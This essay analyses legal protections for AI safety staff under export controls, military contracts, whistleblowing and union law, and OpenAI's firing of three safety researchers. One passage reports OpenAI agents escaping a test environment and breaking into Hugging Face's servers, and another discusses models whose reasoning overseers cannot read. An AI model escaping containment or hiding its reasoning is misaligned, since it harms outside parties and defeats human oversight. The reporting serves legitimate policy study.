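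Civil penalties do not require intent. The statutory maximum is $300,000, adjusted for inflation, or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater. Officials can also take away a person's right to export. According to Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies*, liability falls on the exporter, which can be either the engineer or the employer when an engineer emails controlled drawings overseas. Prosecutors would probably pursue the company first, but an employee who decides on her own to share something cannot count on the company's lawyers to defend her.

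### When a safety order removes safety staff

The June order did lead to a safety improvement. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. It now blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, but it also blocks harmless coding requests more often. The company accepts that government should be able to stop unsafe releases, though under a statute with a fair and transparent process.

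But the same order can obstruct a safety mandate, the safety rules that a developer's staff are responsible for carrying out. Testing a model requires using it, often before its safeguards are in place. Rozenshtein warned that a control on weights might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the flaw that worried the government. About 70% of leading AI researchers in the United States in 2023 were born or educated abroad, according to a Center for Security and Emerging Technology estimate cited in Just Security's *Vetting Foreign AI Talent*.

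Suppose the safety lead with nine days of bioweapons testing left depends on a British biologist who works in San Francisco on an H-1B skilled-worker visa. On the fourth day, a letter like Lutnick's arrives and the company closes the biologist's account. Nobody has asked her to do anything she could refuse, so a law that protects refusal wouldn't help her.

Her American colleagues can keep running prompts, but they need her to judge whether the answers would help an attacker. Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel (2025) explain in *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* that whether they may show her the transcripts depends on what the model wrote. Commerce's ordinary rules often let companies share controlled biological information with citizens of allied countries, including Britain, without a licence. But if a transcript reveals how to turn anthrax into a weapon, the State Department's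 stricter arms regulations may apply, and their exemption for Britain does not cover biological agents. A letter that treats access to the model as an export might also cover its transcripts. Because of both risks, a cautious company lawyer would tell the team not to send her anything.

The company can apply for a licence in her name and attach her résumé. Approval can take a month or more, and she must stay away from the controlled work until then. The test has five days left. The company could wait for her, finish without its best judge of the results, or shorten the test. Managers who already wanted an early release could cite the order as a respectable excuse for shortening it. Bloomfield and colleagues fear that such delays will push companies to use only American testers or to test less.

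If she complains that the shortened test is inadequate, whistleblower law may protect her complaint, but it will not reopen her account. Discrimination law is little help either. The federal ban on discrimination by citizenship status covers citizens, most permanent residents, refugees and people granted asylum, but not workers on temporary visas, and it exempts distinctions that a law or regulation requires.

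Her visa makes all this worse. Employers who sponsor an H-1B worker must certify to the immigration authorities whether she will need an export licence for the technology she will use. Buchalter (2026), a law firm, calls export compliance "directly intertwined" with immigration strategy. Her employer must keep paying her even if it has no work she may lawfully do, which gives it a reason to let her go if the order lasts. If she loses her job, she generally has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change her status or leave the country. A colleague with a green card could object to the same shortened test without risking the right to stay in the country.

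In June Anthropic turned the models off for everyone, so the public was not using a model whose foreign safety staff were locked out. Anthropic may not do that next time. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that the company has since changed its privacy policy to say that it may collect users' citizenship and nationality. If Anthropic can sort its users this way, it could obey a similar order by keeping a model running for Americans while the foreign staff who monitor it lose access.

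### Sending evidence abroad

The biologist might want to take her concerns to the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that helped test Fable 5's safeguards before its release. Whether that would be an export depends mostly on what she sends.

A message saying that the company cut the test short contains no controlled technology, and a summary of the remaining tests usually doesn't either. Either may still breach her confidentiality agreement. Transcripts with detailed instructions for making a toxin can contain controlled technology, as can test prompts that reveal such methods. Sending those to London is an ordinary export, whatever the sender's nationality. While the June order was in force, giving the institute access to the models would also have needed a licence.

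Some exceptions might help. Besides the licence-free route for allied countries, Commerce has an exception for foreign government agencies that work with the United States or its allies on biodefence or on stopping the spread of weapons. It covers only official use and has detailed conditions. A researcher acting alone would have to judge whether those conditions were met, and she would face civil liability if she got it wrong. Commerce's rules also exclude published information, but only if it is available to the public. A confidential report to a regulator, which is what most whistleblower laws encourage, would not qualify.

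No American whistleblower statute appears to excuse an unlicensed export. Most of them restrain employers, whereas the government brings export prosecutions. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives people immunity when they disclose a trade secret in confidence to report a suspected crime, but only from liability under trade-secret law, and only if they report to a lawyer or to a federal, state or local official. European law may protect a report to a European regulator, but it cannot stop an American prosecutor. If the evidence contains technical detail, a foreign employee is much safer taking it to an American agency, because giving it to an official who is a US citizen is not an export, but she then depends on the government whose order shut her out.

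Companies face the same problem when they share results officially. In October 2025 OpenAI told the White House that export controls were among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing" and asked for general permission to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Bloomfield and colleagues propose a narrow exception for approved organisations with screened staff and records open to inspection. The exception would help an evaluator working with a company's consent, but probably not an employee who goes to a foreign government without it.

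Foreign evaluators may now be losing access in any case. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a Financial Times report that the UK institute did not get to test Anthropic's September model before release, although similar American organisations did. The reason is unclear. The administration has not published its review framework for new models, and Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, lists as unknown whether the framework stops companies from sharing models with other governments.

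### Vetting instead of exclusion

Before the June order, officials had considered barring foreign employees at American AI companies from the most advanced models. Industry objections kept the idea out of an executive order that month, according to reporting by The Information cited by Just Security. The main alternative is to vet people individually.

President Trump took a step in that direction about a week before Lutnick's letter. In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), he gave the Pentagon, the Energy Department and the intelligence agencies 120 days to form partnerships with willing companies to secure their models. These partnerships may include help with "personnel vetting". The memorandum does not require companies to vet anyone. It also states that it creates no enforceable rights, so an employee who lost access after a government check could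 not use it to challenge the decision.

Another part of the memorandum could affect safety staff of any nationality. It requires agencies to ensure, by contract or other means, that no company can disable or materially modify an AI system the agencies rely on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military has an obvious interest in this rule, but an engineer who discovered a dangerous fault in such a system might need the government's permission to fix it.

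Just Security sets out a fuller scheme, based on the technology control plans that defence contractors use to manage foreign employees' access. Most staff would face only a check of their immigration status and government watchlists. People who use unreleased models or run weapons-related tests would also be asked about regular travel and continuing ties to certain countries. The few who could move a model's weights or turn off its safeguards would get the closest scrutiny, including continuous checks. This is far better than a blanket ban, because access would depend mainly on people's conduct and contacts. But the State Department's policy is to deny arms-technology licences for Chinese nationals, so companies might still have to keep them out of some weapons-related tests even if they passed the vetting.

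The scheme also puts the heaviest scrutiny on people who do safety work. California law generally entitles job candidates to be told about an outside background investigation and to request a copy of the report. The article suggests that the government could withhold sensitive intelligence and send the company only a recommendation, or that Congress could override the state's requirements for certain jobs. It does not propose an appeal, so a tester who had annoyed her managers or an official could lose her access for reasons she never learned and could not contest.

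### China's limits on travel and its duty to assist

China has restricted AI staff's travel. In early 2025 The Wall Street Journal reported that officials had told leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States and its allies unless the trip was urgent. Those who travelled had to report their plans to the authorities beforehand and whom they had met afterwards. The Information reported soon afterwards that the AI company DeepSeek had limited some employees' foreign travel and that its parent company was holding their passports. In March 2026, according to the Financial Times, the authorities stopped two co-founders of the AI company Manus from leaving while officials reviewed its sale to Meta.

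These reports concern commercial secrets and valuable expertise, and none describes an order to drop a safety test. But travel limits make it harder for staff to protect themselves by leaving. A researcher without a passport can resign, but she cannot easily join a foreign competitor or meet a foreign evaluator in person. Foreign staff in the United States, such as the British biologist, can still resign, go home and work for another laboratory.

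Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires all organisations and citizens to support, assist and cooperate with national intelligence work in accordance with the law. Lutnick's letter, by comparison, restricted what a company could share and did not oblige any employee to assist an agency. Under the Chinese law, people who obstruct intelligence work can face up to 15 days' detention, or prosecution if the obstruction amounts to a crime. The state can compensate people who lose property by helping, but the law contains no right to refuse on grounds of conscience or safety. It forbids retaliation against people who report intelligence officers for abusing their powers, but a researcher who declined a lawful request would have no abuse to report and would face the same difficulty as an American employee who refuses a lawful order.

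## Google DeepMind's promises and its parent's military contract

When Google bought DeepMind in 2014, it reportedly promised to keep DeepMind's technology out of military hands. Google's classified Pentagon contract of April 2026 covers Gemini, which DeepMind's staff help to build. Anthropic had refused similar terms two months earlier, but DeepMind's staff had to oppose their own parent company. They tried petitions, a counter-proposal, resignation, a formal whistleblowing complaint and a union.

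### How the promise ended

Google has not published the terms of its purchase of DeepMind. Alex Turner's *I tried to stop Google DeepMind's Pentagon deal. Then I quit* (2026) quotes Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind and was its chief executive until 2026, as saying the terms specified that "no technology coming out of DeepMind will be used for military or intelligence purposes". A separate contract, the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, reportedly prevented Google from unilaterally taking over DeepMind's intellectual property. According to 9to5Google, an ethics board would control any artificial general intelligence (AI about as capable as people at most tasks) that DeepMind built. Outsiders did not know who sat on the board.

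Hassabis wanted firmer protection, so he tried to negotiate a separate legal structure for DeepMind with a semi-independent board. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, refused. Hassabis later told a biographer he had concluded that even a governance board "probably wouldn't do the right thing when it came to the crunch" (quoted in Turner, 2026, *Why I left Google DeepMind*). He decided instead to earn the trust of Google's leaders so that he would be part of the discussion when a safety question came up.

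In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Google gave up the contract and published AI principles that ruled out weapons and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". The same year, DeepMind, Hassabis and Jeff Dean, a senior Google engineer, signed a pledge to "neither participate in nor support" the development or use of lethal autonomous weapons, which attack targets without human intervention.

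On 4 February 2025, Hassabis co-wrote a post announcing new principles without the bans on weapons and surveillance. He later told an interviewer that the world had become more dangerous and that Google needed to work with governments, which are serious reasons for changing the policy. He also said "nothing's changed about our principles", because they had always required benefits to substantially outweigh the risk of harm. But the policy did change. The 2018 principles listed things Google would not build whatever the benefits, and Google can now approve any of them by weighing benefits against risks in each case.

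Google signed the Pentagon contract on 27 April 2026, hours after more than 600 employees had publicly asked Pichai to reject it, according to IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'*. The reported text allows "any lawful government purpose" and requires Google to help adjust its safety settings at the government's request. It states that the system "should not be used for" domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons "without appropriate human oversight and control". But Engadget's *Google's Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize* notes that Google has no right to control or veto the government's decisions about how to use the system.

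Google has said that its military agreements include restrictions on both uses. Turner thinks the restrictions have no force, because "should not" creates no obligation. A court might give the wording more force than he does. But to enforce the restrictions, Google would first have to discover a breach on a classified network, then argue about what "appropriate" oversight means with a customer whose decisions it has agreed not to veto.

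Managers told staff that supplying commercial models on industry-standard terms was "a responsible approach to supporting national security". Financial Express' *Google DeepMind staff resign over AI deals with US military* reports that the company told the BBC it follows "a consistent process" for reviewing public-sector contracts, which includes checking them against its AI principles. These reviews sometimes stop projects. In February 2026 Google left a $100 million Pentagon contest to develop voice-controlled drone swarms after an internal ethics review, though it cited a lack of resources. The reviewers could judge that project because they knew what the drones were for, but they have much less to assess when a contract allows any lawful purpose.

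### Why the owner could prevail

The laboratory's British company, DeepMind Technologies Limited, has its own directors, who sign off its annual accounts, such as the *Directors' Report and Financial Statements* (2022). Section 173 of the Companies Act 2006 requires each director to exercise independent judgment. A director who voted as Google told her, without considering what was good for DeepMind, would breach that duty even if Google had appointed her.

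But the duty does not require directors to keep an old promise or protect the public. Section 172 tells them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, here Google's group, while having regard to matters such as its employees and reputation. Section 173 also lets directors follow an agreement that limits their discretion, if the company validly entered into it, or act as the company's constitution authorises. Many British companies' constitutions let holders of 75% of the votes instruct the board, so an owner with all the votes can do so alone.

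Employees cannot sue over a breach, because directors owe these duties to the company. The board normally decides whether the company sues, though a shareholder can sometimes sue on its behalf. Shareholders can also forgive many breaches, and under section 168 they can remove a director by a simple majority, whatever any agreement with her says. So although a DeepMind director could lawfully have voted against military work, Google could lawfully have replaced her.

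DeepMind's board probably never voted on the Pentagon contract. The contract was with Google, and a subsidiary's board has no say over its parent's contracts. The London directors would have had a decision to make only if Google had needed something from DeepMind, such as staff time or rights to its technology. DeepMind has long earned its revenue by supplying research to the rest of the group, so a refusal would have gone against its main customer as well as its owner.

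The 2014 promise was potentially stronger because it was in a contract. Those who sold DeepMind, including its founders, were best placed to enforce it. They would have to show that the term was still in force and that it covered Gemini, which a combined team in London and California develops. Google could reply that Hassabis had accepted the change when he helped announce the new principles. If DeepMind was a party to the contract, Google now controls whether it sues.

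Employees have an even weaker claim. Under English law, which may not govern the sale contract, someone outside a contract can enforce one of its terms if the contract says so or the term is meant to benefit them. A ban on military use more obviously benefits possible victims of war than engineers, and lawyers drafting company sales usually exclude outsiders' rights. The 2018 pledge was a public declaration, so there was no other party who could sue to enforce it.

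That left Hassabis's influence inside Google. Turner argues that the contract's terms show this influence had little effect, though he allows that Hassabis may have prevented something worse. It also depended on Hassabis staying chief executive, and he has since become chairman. *Google's DeepMind is having an identity crisis* (Nolan, 2026) describes a laboratory that now has to compete without him and Dean.

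### What the staff tried

DeepMind employees had objected to military work well before the Pentagon deal. GZERO Media's *Deep conflict at DeepMind* reports that about 200 of them, roughly 5% of the staff, signed a letter in May 2024 urging the company to drop its military contracts. According to The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026), one employee said leaders ignored petitions and gave "non-answers" at staff meetings.

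Turner, who worked on AI safety, began a more targeted campaign in February 2026. He reasoned that Google could manage without a hundred ordinary engineers but not without Dean, by then its chief scientist. He and his friends gathered about 250 signatures on a petition asking Dean to stop any deal that crossed the limits Anthropic was defending. Dean did not publicly oppose Google's own deal, but he joined the brief that employees of rival companies filed in support of Anthropic.

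The New York Times, which Turner quotes, reported that the brief added to some officials' worries about relying on Google, because they remembered Maven and feared the company might back out again. By making Google look like a less dependable supplier, staff may have delayed the contract by a few weeks.

Turner also wrote a 25-page counter-proposal, partly during his holiday. It would have required human control over each use of force and forbidden using AI to turn bulk data into profiles of people not already under investigation. A neutral auditor would have checked compliance with the rule on force. Inside Google, the chief scientist would have appointed a seven-person review body, with two seats for the cloud division, which sells to the government. The body could have delayed a deal by up to ten days but not blocked it. An annual report to AI staff would have disclosed any decision to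 overrule the body.

On 1 April Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy staff evaluate it. They passed him to junior colleagues, who liked it but expected a response to take months. The senior staff never gave him an answer, and Google signed the deal before the end of April. Turner learned of it at 11:45 p.m. from a group chat.

He concedes that the Pentagon would have rejected his terms, but says Google could then have walked away. Another weakness was that the plan relied on the chief scientist to appoint the reviewers. Dean left that post in August to launch a start-up, and Google would then have chosen his successor.

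The employees' letter to Pichai did not stop the contract either. Turner left on 9 June. René Mayrhofer, a security leader at Google, also resigned that month and complained that top managers made such decisions without internal debate, according to eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has 'Lost Its Moral Compass'*. The research scientist Andreas Kirsch and the engineer Sofia Liguori left in October. IBTimes UK's *Google DeepMind Staff Break Silence on Military AI Deals* reports that one colleague feared a "changing of the guard", with newcomers replacing the people who objected.

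None of these departures is known to have changed the contract. Protest had worked in 2018, but current and former employees told Nolan (2026, *UK-based Google DeepMind workers vote to unionize over military AI contracts*) that layoffs and cost-cutting had since weakened their position. Google had also seen a rival punished for refusing the Pentagon, so giving in to its staff was riskier than it had been over Maven.

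### Kirsch's disclosure and British whistleblowing law

The resignations exposed a problem with DeepMind's contracts. In 2024 Kirsch had signed a confidentiality agreement with a non-disparagement clause, which forbids current and former employees to criticise the company. He wrote that the clause "forbids any criticism forever" and made no exception for protected disclosures. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, Kirsch says he raised this in a formal protected disclosure in September 2026 and nothing changed.

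Whatever a worker calls her complaint, it is a protected disclosure under the Employment Rights Act 1996 only if she discloses information and reasonably believes that it tends to show one of several kinds of wrongdoing or danger. These include a crime, a breach of a legal obligation, a danger to someone's health or safety, and the deliberate concealment of any of them. Her belief can be reasonable even if it is mistaken.

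She must also reasonably believe that the disclosure is in the public interest. Parliament added this test in 2013 to stop employees from using whistleblowing law for private contract disputes. The Court of Appeal has applied it generously. In *Chesterton Global v Nurmohamed* (2017), an estate agent complained that his firm had misstated its accounts and so reduced the commission of about 100 managers, including himself. The court accepted that his complaint could meet the test even though he was thinking mainly of his own pay.

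Kirsch would probably pass the public-interest test easily, since the clause could keep people from hearing about dangerous AI. He would find it harder to show a qualifying kind of wrongdoing. The law already makes such a clause partly void, so merely having it in a contract may not breach any legal obligation. He would have a better argument if he could show that Google was using the clause to conceal a danger.

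A complaint that the Pentagon contract is immoral would not qualify, because Google could lawfully sign it. But a danger to health or safety counts even when nobody is breaking the law, and it can be abroad. If an engineer had test results showing that Gemini often mistakes civilians for fighters in drone footage, she could make a protected disclosure even though the military work was lawful. Many American statutes would not cover such a disclosure.

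The danger must have happened already, be happening now or be "likely", which the Employment Appeal Tribunal has interpreted as more than a possibility. This makes the law poorly suited to rare catastrophes. The safety lead with nine days of testing left might estimate a 2% chance that her model helps someone build a biological weapon. That is ample reason to finish the test, but a tribunal could decide that the danger was not likely. She would be safer reporting a breach of a legal duty to test, if the company had such a duty.

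Her protection also depends on whom she tells. A report to her employer has the fewest conditions, and she can go to an officially listed regulator if she reasonably believes that her information is substantially true. If she goes to a newspaper, she must usually also show that she is not acting for personal gain, that going public was reasonable, and that she had either raised the matter internally first or had good reason not to, such as a fear of retaliation. The conditions are looser for exceptionally serious matters.

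If her employer dismisses her for a protected disclosure, she can bring a claim however short her time in the job. She can also apply within seven days for interim relief. If the tribunal thinks her claim is likely to succeed, it can order the employer to keep paying her until the full hearing. The money helps with rent and legal bills, but the employer does not have to let her return to work.

A disclosure loses protection if the worker commits an offence by making it. For someone working on a British defence contract, the obvious risk is breaching the Official Secrets Act 1989. It is less clear how the exclusion applies to American secrets, because the 1996 Act does not specify whether a foreign offence counts. A more basic problem is that most London researchers do not know how the Pentagon uses Gemini. Kirsch said that Google seemed to have limited visibility into that use.

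### The lifetime clause

Section 43J of the Employment Rights Act makes any agreement between a worker and her employer void to the extent that it would prevent a protected disclosure. The engineer with the drone results could therefore ignore DeepMind's clause if her report met the tests for such a disclosure. The rest of the clause would remain in force. Section 43J does not protect Liguori's statement to the BBC that Google's military work made her ashamed, because that was an opinion.

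Before speaking, an employee therefore has to predict how a tribunal would classify her words. One employee doubted that Google could enforce the clause and thought its purpose was instead "to basically intimidate people", according to Washington Post reporting in NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks*. Google said it had "always encouraged an open dialogue about safety and responsibility" and that staff could raise concerns through internal channels.

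Liguori and Kirsch went public about the clause on 21 October, after Kirsch's formal disclosure had produced no visible change in a month. Other employees checked their contracts, and dozens joined a discussion on an internal messaging platform. The publicity produced a change in nine days, when an executive told staff on 30 October that Google would not enforce the clause against people who leave. On 3 November a spokesperson said that the clause in new contracts no longer applied after employment ended. OpenAI had retreated from a similar term in its exit agreements in 2024.

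The concession did not amend existing contracts. A former employee whom Google sued could cite the executive's announcement, and a court might hold the company to it, but she could not count on that. By 1 December, Google was considering changing existing contracts too, according to Steinhorn. Current employees still may not disparage the company, though their criticism would be the most useful to anyone trying to stop a release.

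### The union and what it can bargain for

In spring 2026, DeepMind members of the Communication Workers Union (CWU) voted by 98% to seek recognition for the CWU and a second union, Unite. They wanted Google to restore its old ban on weapons and unlawful surveillance, set up an independent ethics body and let individuals refuse projects on moral grounds. Only CWU members voted, so the result does not show what most staff think.

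In May, Google declined "to bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday", as a spokesperson put it in Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026). It agreed to talks through Acas, the public mediation service, according to CWU's *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026). These failed, and the CWU accused managers of treating the talks as "an administrative box-ticking exercise", while Google said it had acted in good faith and listened to staff on both sides.

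On 12 November the unions applied to the Central Arbitration Committee, the public body that can order an employer to recognise a union. According to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026), which relays reporting by WIRED, the application covers about 1,000 staff in product-focused roles. Steinhorn puts the number at 1,200. Before a ballot, the committee must accept the application and decide which workers it covers. On 1 December Steinhorn described the vote as coming soon but gave no date.

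The unions will win if more people vote yes than no. Under the rules before the Employment Rights Act 2025, they would also have needed yes votes from 40% of the people covered, or 480 of 1,200. The Act also gives unions a right of access to workplaces. Google has agreed to let a different union, Prospect, recruit at its British offices (Stan, 2026, *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*), but that agreement does not oblige it to bargain with anyone.

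Google now argues that even a recognised union could negotiate only about pay, hours and holidays. It is right about compulsory bargaining, which the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 limits to those three matters unless the two sides agree to add others. If they cannot agree how to negotiate, the committee can impose a procedure that the courts will enforce, but it cannot make Google accept any particular deal or discuss letting staff refuse work on moral grounds.

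Staff could try to win the right by striking. One employee told The National that colleagues would consider going on a research strike or refusing to improve Gemini. British law protects unions from being sued for organising a strike only if the dispute is mainly about matters such as employment terms or the allocation of work. A strike only to end Google's contracts with the American or Israeli military would probably look political.

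The demand for a right of refusal could be different, because it might count as a trade dispute. In 1977 a broadcasting union threatened to stop the BBC from transmitting the FA Cup final to apartheid South Africa. The Court of Appeal held in *BBC v Hearn* that this was not a trade dispute. But Lord Denning suggested that it might have become one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts and the BBC had refused. DeepMind's organisers are asking for almost the same kind of term.

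They could not confidently rely on it. In 1982 Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union cannot turn an unrelated dispute into one about employment terms just by demanding a new clause. Still, the DeepMind demand concerns members' own work, so it has a better chance than a demand about Google's customers.

### What a right to refuse would cover

British employees already have some protection for refusing work on safety grounds. An employer may not dismiss someone for taking appropriate steps to protect herself or others from a danger she reasonably believes is serious and imminent. In *Masiak v City Restaurants* (1999), a chef had refused to cook chicken he thought unfit to eat. The Employment Appeal Tribunal held that "others" could include members of the public. An AI engineer could cite that case, but she would have more trouble than the chef showing that the danger was imminent.

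Equality law might help a committed pacifist, since it protects serious philosophical beliefs as well as religion, but it does not give her a general right to choose her work. An employer can often justify a rule that applies to everyone if the rule is a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim.

Doctors and nurses have a legal protection closer to what the DeepMind organisers want. Under section 4 of the Abortion Act 1967, nobody has a duty, by contract or otherwise, to participate in an abortion if they have a conscientious objection to it. Objectors do not need to show that the procedure is illegal or dangerous. If someone disputes their objection, they must prove that it is genuine, and they cannot refuse treatment needed to save the patient's life or prevent grave permanent injury.

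Courts have read the word "participate" narrowly. Barbara Janaway, a doctor's secretary, refused to type a letter referring a patient for a possible abortion and lost her job. The House of Lords ruled against her in 1988. In 2014 the Supreme Court ruled against two Glasgow midwives who objected to supervising and supporting the staff who carried out abortions, holding that the right to refuse covered only hands-on involvement.

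Most DeepMind engineers' work is further removed from combat than Janaway's was from the operating theatre, because they improve a general model that schools and hospitals use as well as the Pentagon. A clause modelled on section 4 would protect an engineer told to tune Gemini for choosing targets, but probably not a colleague who improves its general object recognition. The organisers could ask for a broader clause, but Google would then reasonably ask whether anyone could refuse to work on Gemini at all. The New Jersey court had a similar worry in Grace Pierce's case.

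When a nurse refuses on moral grounds to take part in a procedure, the hospital can usually find another nurse. A similar right would let the safety lead refuse to approve an untested model without losing her job, but it would not stop her manager from asking someone else to sign.

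## OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

On 1 October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. The company says they mishandled sensitive information, and the researchers say this was a pretext. No government or parent company is known to have wanted them fired. But a company that had given in to outside pressure could use the same accusation to remove a safety lead who resisted, and she would find it hard to disprove.

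### From the Hugging Face inquiry to the dismissals

In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents (AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own) escaped a test environment and broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI agreed to let METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI risks, conduct a limited investigation, and Korbak became the technical contact.

According to Wall Street Journal reporting in Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, the vice president of research and safety wanted to keep OpenAI's intellectual property from outsiders, while Korbak, the company's contact with METR, complained internally that METR would get too little access. METR hired Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist at the safety nonprofit Redwood Research, to help read the agents' logs. Korbak wrote to him on OpenAI's Slack and also on Signal, an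 encrypted messaging app.

Balesni worked on the same investigation, but his main cause was monitorability. Today's models write out much of their reasoning as text before they answer, which lets people check it for signs of misbehaviour. Balesni wanted AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He says he discussed his proposal with a board member and a senior executive, and that OpenAI authorised him to talk to Greenblatt about it. He says he removed company secrets before sending Greenblatt a copy.

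On 1 September, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's Astra model used a new technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. To find the source, OpenAI's security team called in several employees, including these three, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Balesni says the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt and the researchers deny leaking anything to The Information. Some of the researchers had set their Signal chats with Greenblatt to disappear. A week later, OpenAI called the three to simultaneous meetings at 2 p.m. and fired them.

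The three researchers say OpenAI gave them different reasons. Korbak says the company objected to how he had communicated with METR but gave no details and put nothing in writing. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). Balesni says OpenAI told him he was speaking too much to outside safety organisations. Wang says it accused her of repeatedly opening an executive's email. She had been given access to the inbox for recruiting and had asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so. She says she opened a sensitive message by mistake and told the executive within minutes.

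### What is established and what is disputed

Nobody disputes that OpenAI ran a leak inquiry, that some of the three researchers used a messaging app the company had not approved, or that all three had openly raised safety concerns. The dispute is over whether they disclosed anything they should not have, and whether their advocacy influenced the decision to dismiss them.

In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter to three of the company's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni denied acting outside their jobs. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to bring in independent auditors, preserve monitorability and write clear rules for working with outside experts. OpenAI's research leaders replied on 9 October that they supported outside assessment and agreed that monitorability needed an industry-wide commitment. They also said the investigation had found "a significant breach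 of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter", according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). The company told NPR the three had broken its policies more than once and that the violations went beyond their work with the evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*. OpenAI has not said publicly what they disclosed.

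In *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, Wiblin thinks OpenAI's reasons looked like pretexts because they were weak and differed from person to person, even though the company fired all three at once. Wang's case is the strangest. A spokeswoman later said OpenAI had no problem with her access to the inbox itself, so it is unclear what she did wrong. But the public evidence does not settle whether the reasons were pretexts. The researchers cannot know everything the investigators found, and the leak inquiry gave the company a reason to examine them that was unrelated to silencing critics.

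Twenty House Democrats asked OpenAI on 29 October what the three researchers had shared, with whom, and why that justified firing them. They requested answers by 13 November, according to Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (2026). As members of the minority party, they could not compel OpenAI to respond.

### How an employee proves retaliation

As at-will employees, the researchers would have to show that OpenAI fired them for a reason the law forbids. To prove retaliation, an American employee must generally show that she did something the law protects, that her employer knew about it, and that the employer punished her because of it.

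The researchers would probably have the most trouble showing that they did something the law protects. Making a model harder to monitor may be reckless, but many whistleblower laws would not protect a complaint about it unless a statute or regulation forbids it. Those laws also don't usually protect a conversation with METR, which is neither a government agency nor part of OpenAI. Korbak's internal complaint about METR's access might be the act most likely to qualify for protection, if he could connect it to a legal duty to report the incident accurately.

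It would be easy to prove that OpenAI knew what Balesni and Korbak had posted. Balesni had shared a link to Greenblatt's proposal in a Slack channel that included OpenAI's chief scientist. Korbak had written in a public post, which the newsletter thezvi quotes, that he was "quite unhappy with much of what OpenAI does".

The causal link is harder to prove. Employees often rely on timing, but timing proves little when something else happened in between. In *Clark County School District v. Breeden* (2001), the Supreme Court ruled against a school employee whose supervisor had been considering her transfer before learning that she had sued. The Court held that going ahead with an existing plan was no evidence of retaliation. OpenAI could say that it had tolerated the researchers' criticism for months and acted only after the leak. It could also point out that it had not fired all 394 employees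 who signed a petition, which Wang helped inspire, to slow AI development. The researchers could ask what happened to other staff who used Signal. If the company had let those employees off with a warning, its explanation would look much weaker.

Many federal claims follow *McDonnell Douglas v. Green* (1973) on who must prove what about the employer's reason. Once the employee has made a basic case, the employer must offer a lawful reason and some evidence for it, but does not have to prove that the reason is true. The employee must then prove that it is a pretext. Under many of these laws, she must also show that she would have kept her job if she had not complained. Courts commonly ask whether the employer honestly believed its reason, so a company can win even if its investigators got the facts wrong.

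Other statutes require employees to prove less. Trevor Murray, a research strategist at the bank UBS, had to certify that his reports on mortgage securities reflected his own views. He told his supervisor that colleagues on the trading desk were pressing him to skew them. The supervisor recommended removing him, and UBS fired him, citing financial difficulties. Murray sued under the Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which protects people who report fraud at listed companies. The act requires an employee to show only that reporting the fraud contributed to the dismissal. The employer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have dismissed the employee anyway.

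In *Murray v. UBS Securities* (2024), the Supreme Court unanimously held that Murray did not also have to prove that UBS meant to retaliate. An appeals court has since ordered a new trial because of a different fault in the jury instructions. California's whistleblower law has a similar rule for acts it protects. If such a rule applied to the OpenAI researchers, the company could not win just by repeating "breach of trust". It would have to show what each researcher did and persuade a jury that it would have fired them for it even if they had done nothing the law protects.

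### When sharing information is the job

Safety researchers are easier to accuse of leaking than most staff, because their work requires them to share information with outsiders. Korbak could not have helped METR reconstruct the attack without discussing how OpenAI's agents worked. An investigator who looks hard enough through a long exchange of that kind will probably find something to call sensitive.

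He would also need to know which rules applied. Korbak and colleagues wrote that OpenAI was developing its policies for the inquiry "in real time". OpenAI answers that its policies were clear. Both could be right if the general policy on secrets was clear but nobody had explained how it applied to an outside investigator the company had let in. Korbak may also have disclosed no secrets and still broken a rule by using Signal. OpenAI's first statement accused the three of mishandling information "outside established company procedures", which could describe either disclosing secrets or using Signal.

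Korbak calls the disappearing-messages setting a "basic security best practice", and encrypted messages that delete themselves are harder to steal. But OpenAI cannot check what the deleted messages contained, and the researchers cannot produce them to prove that they were harmless. Publishing any surviving messages might disclose the information that the company accuses the researchers of mishandling.

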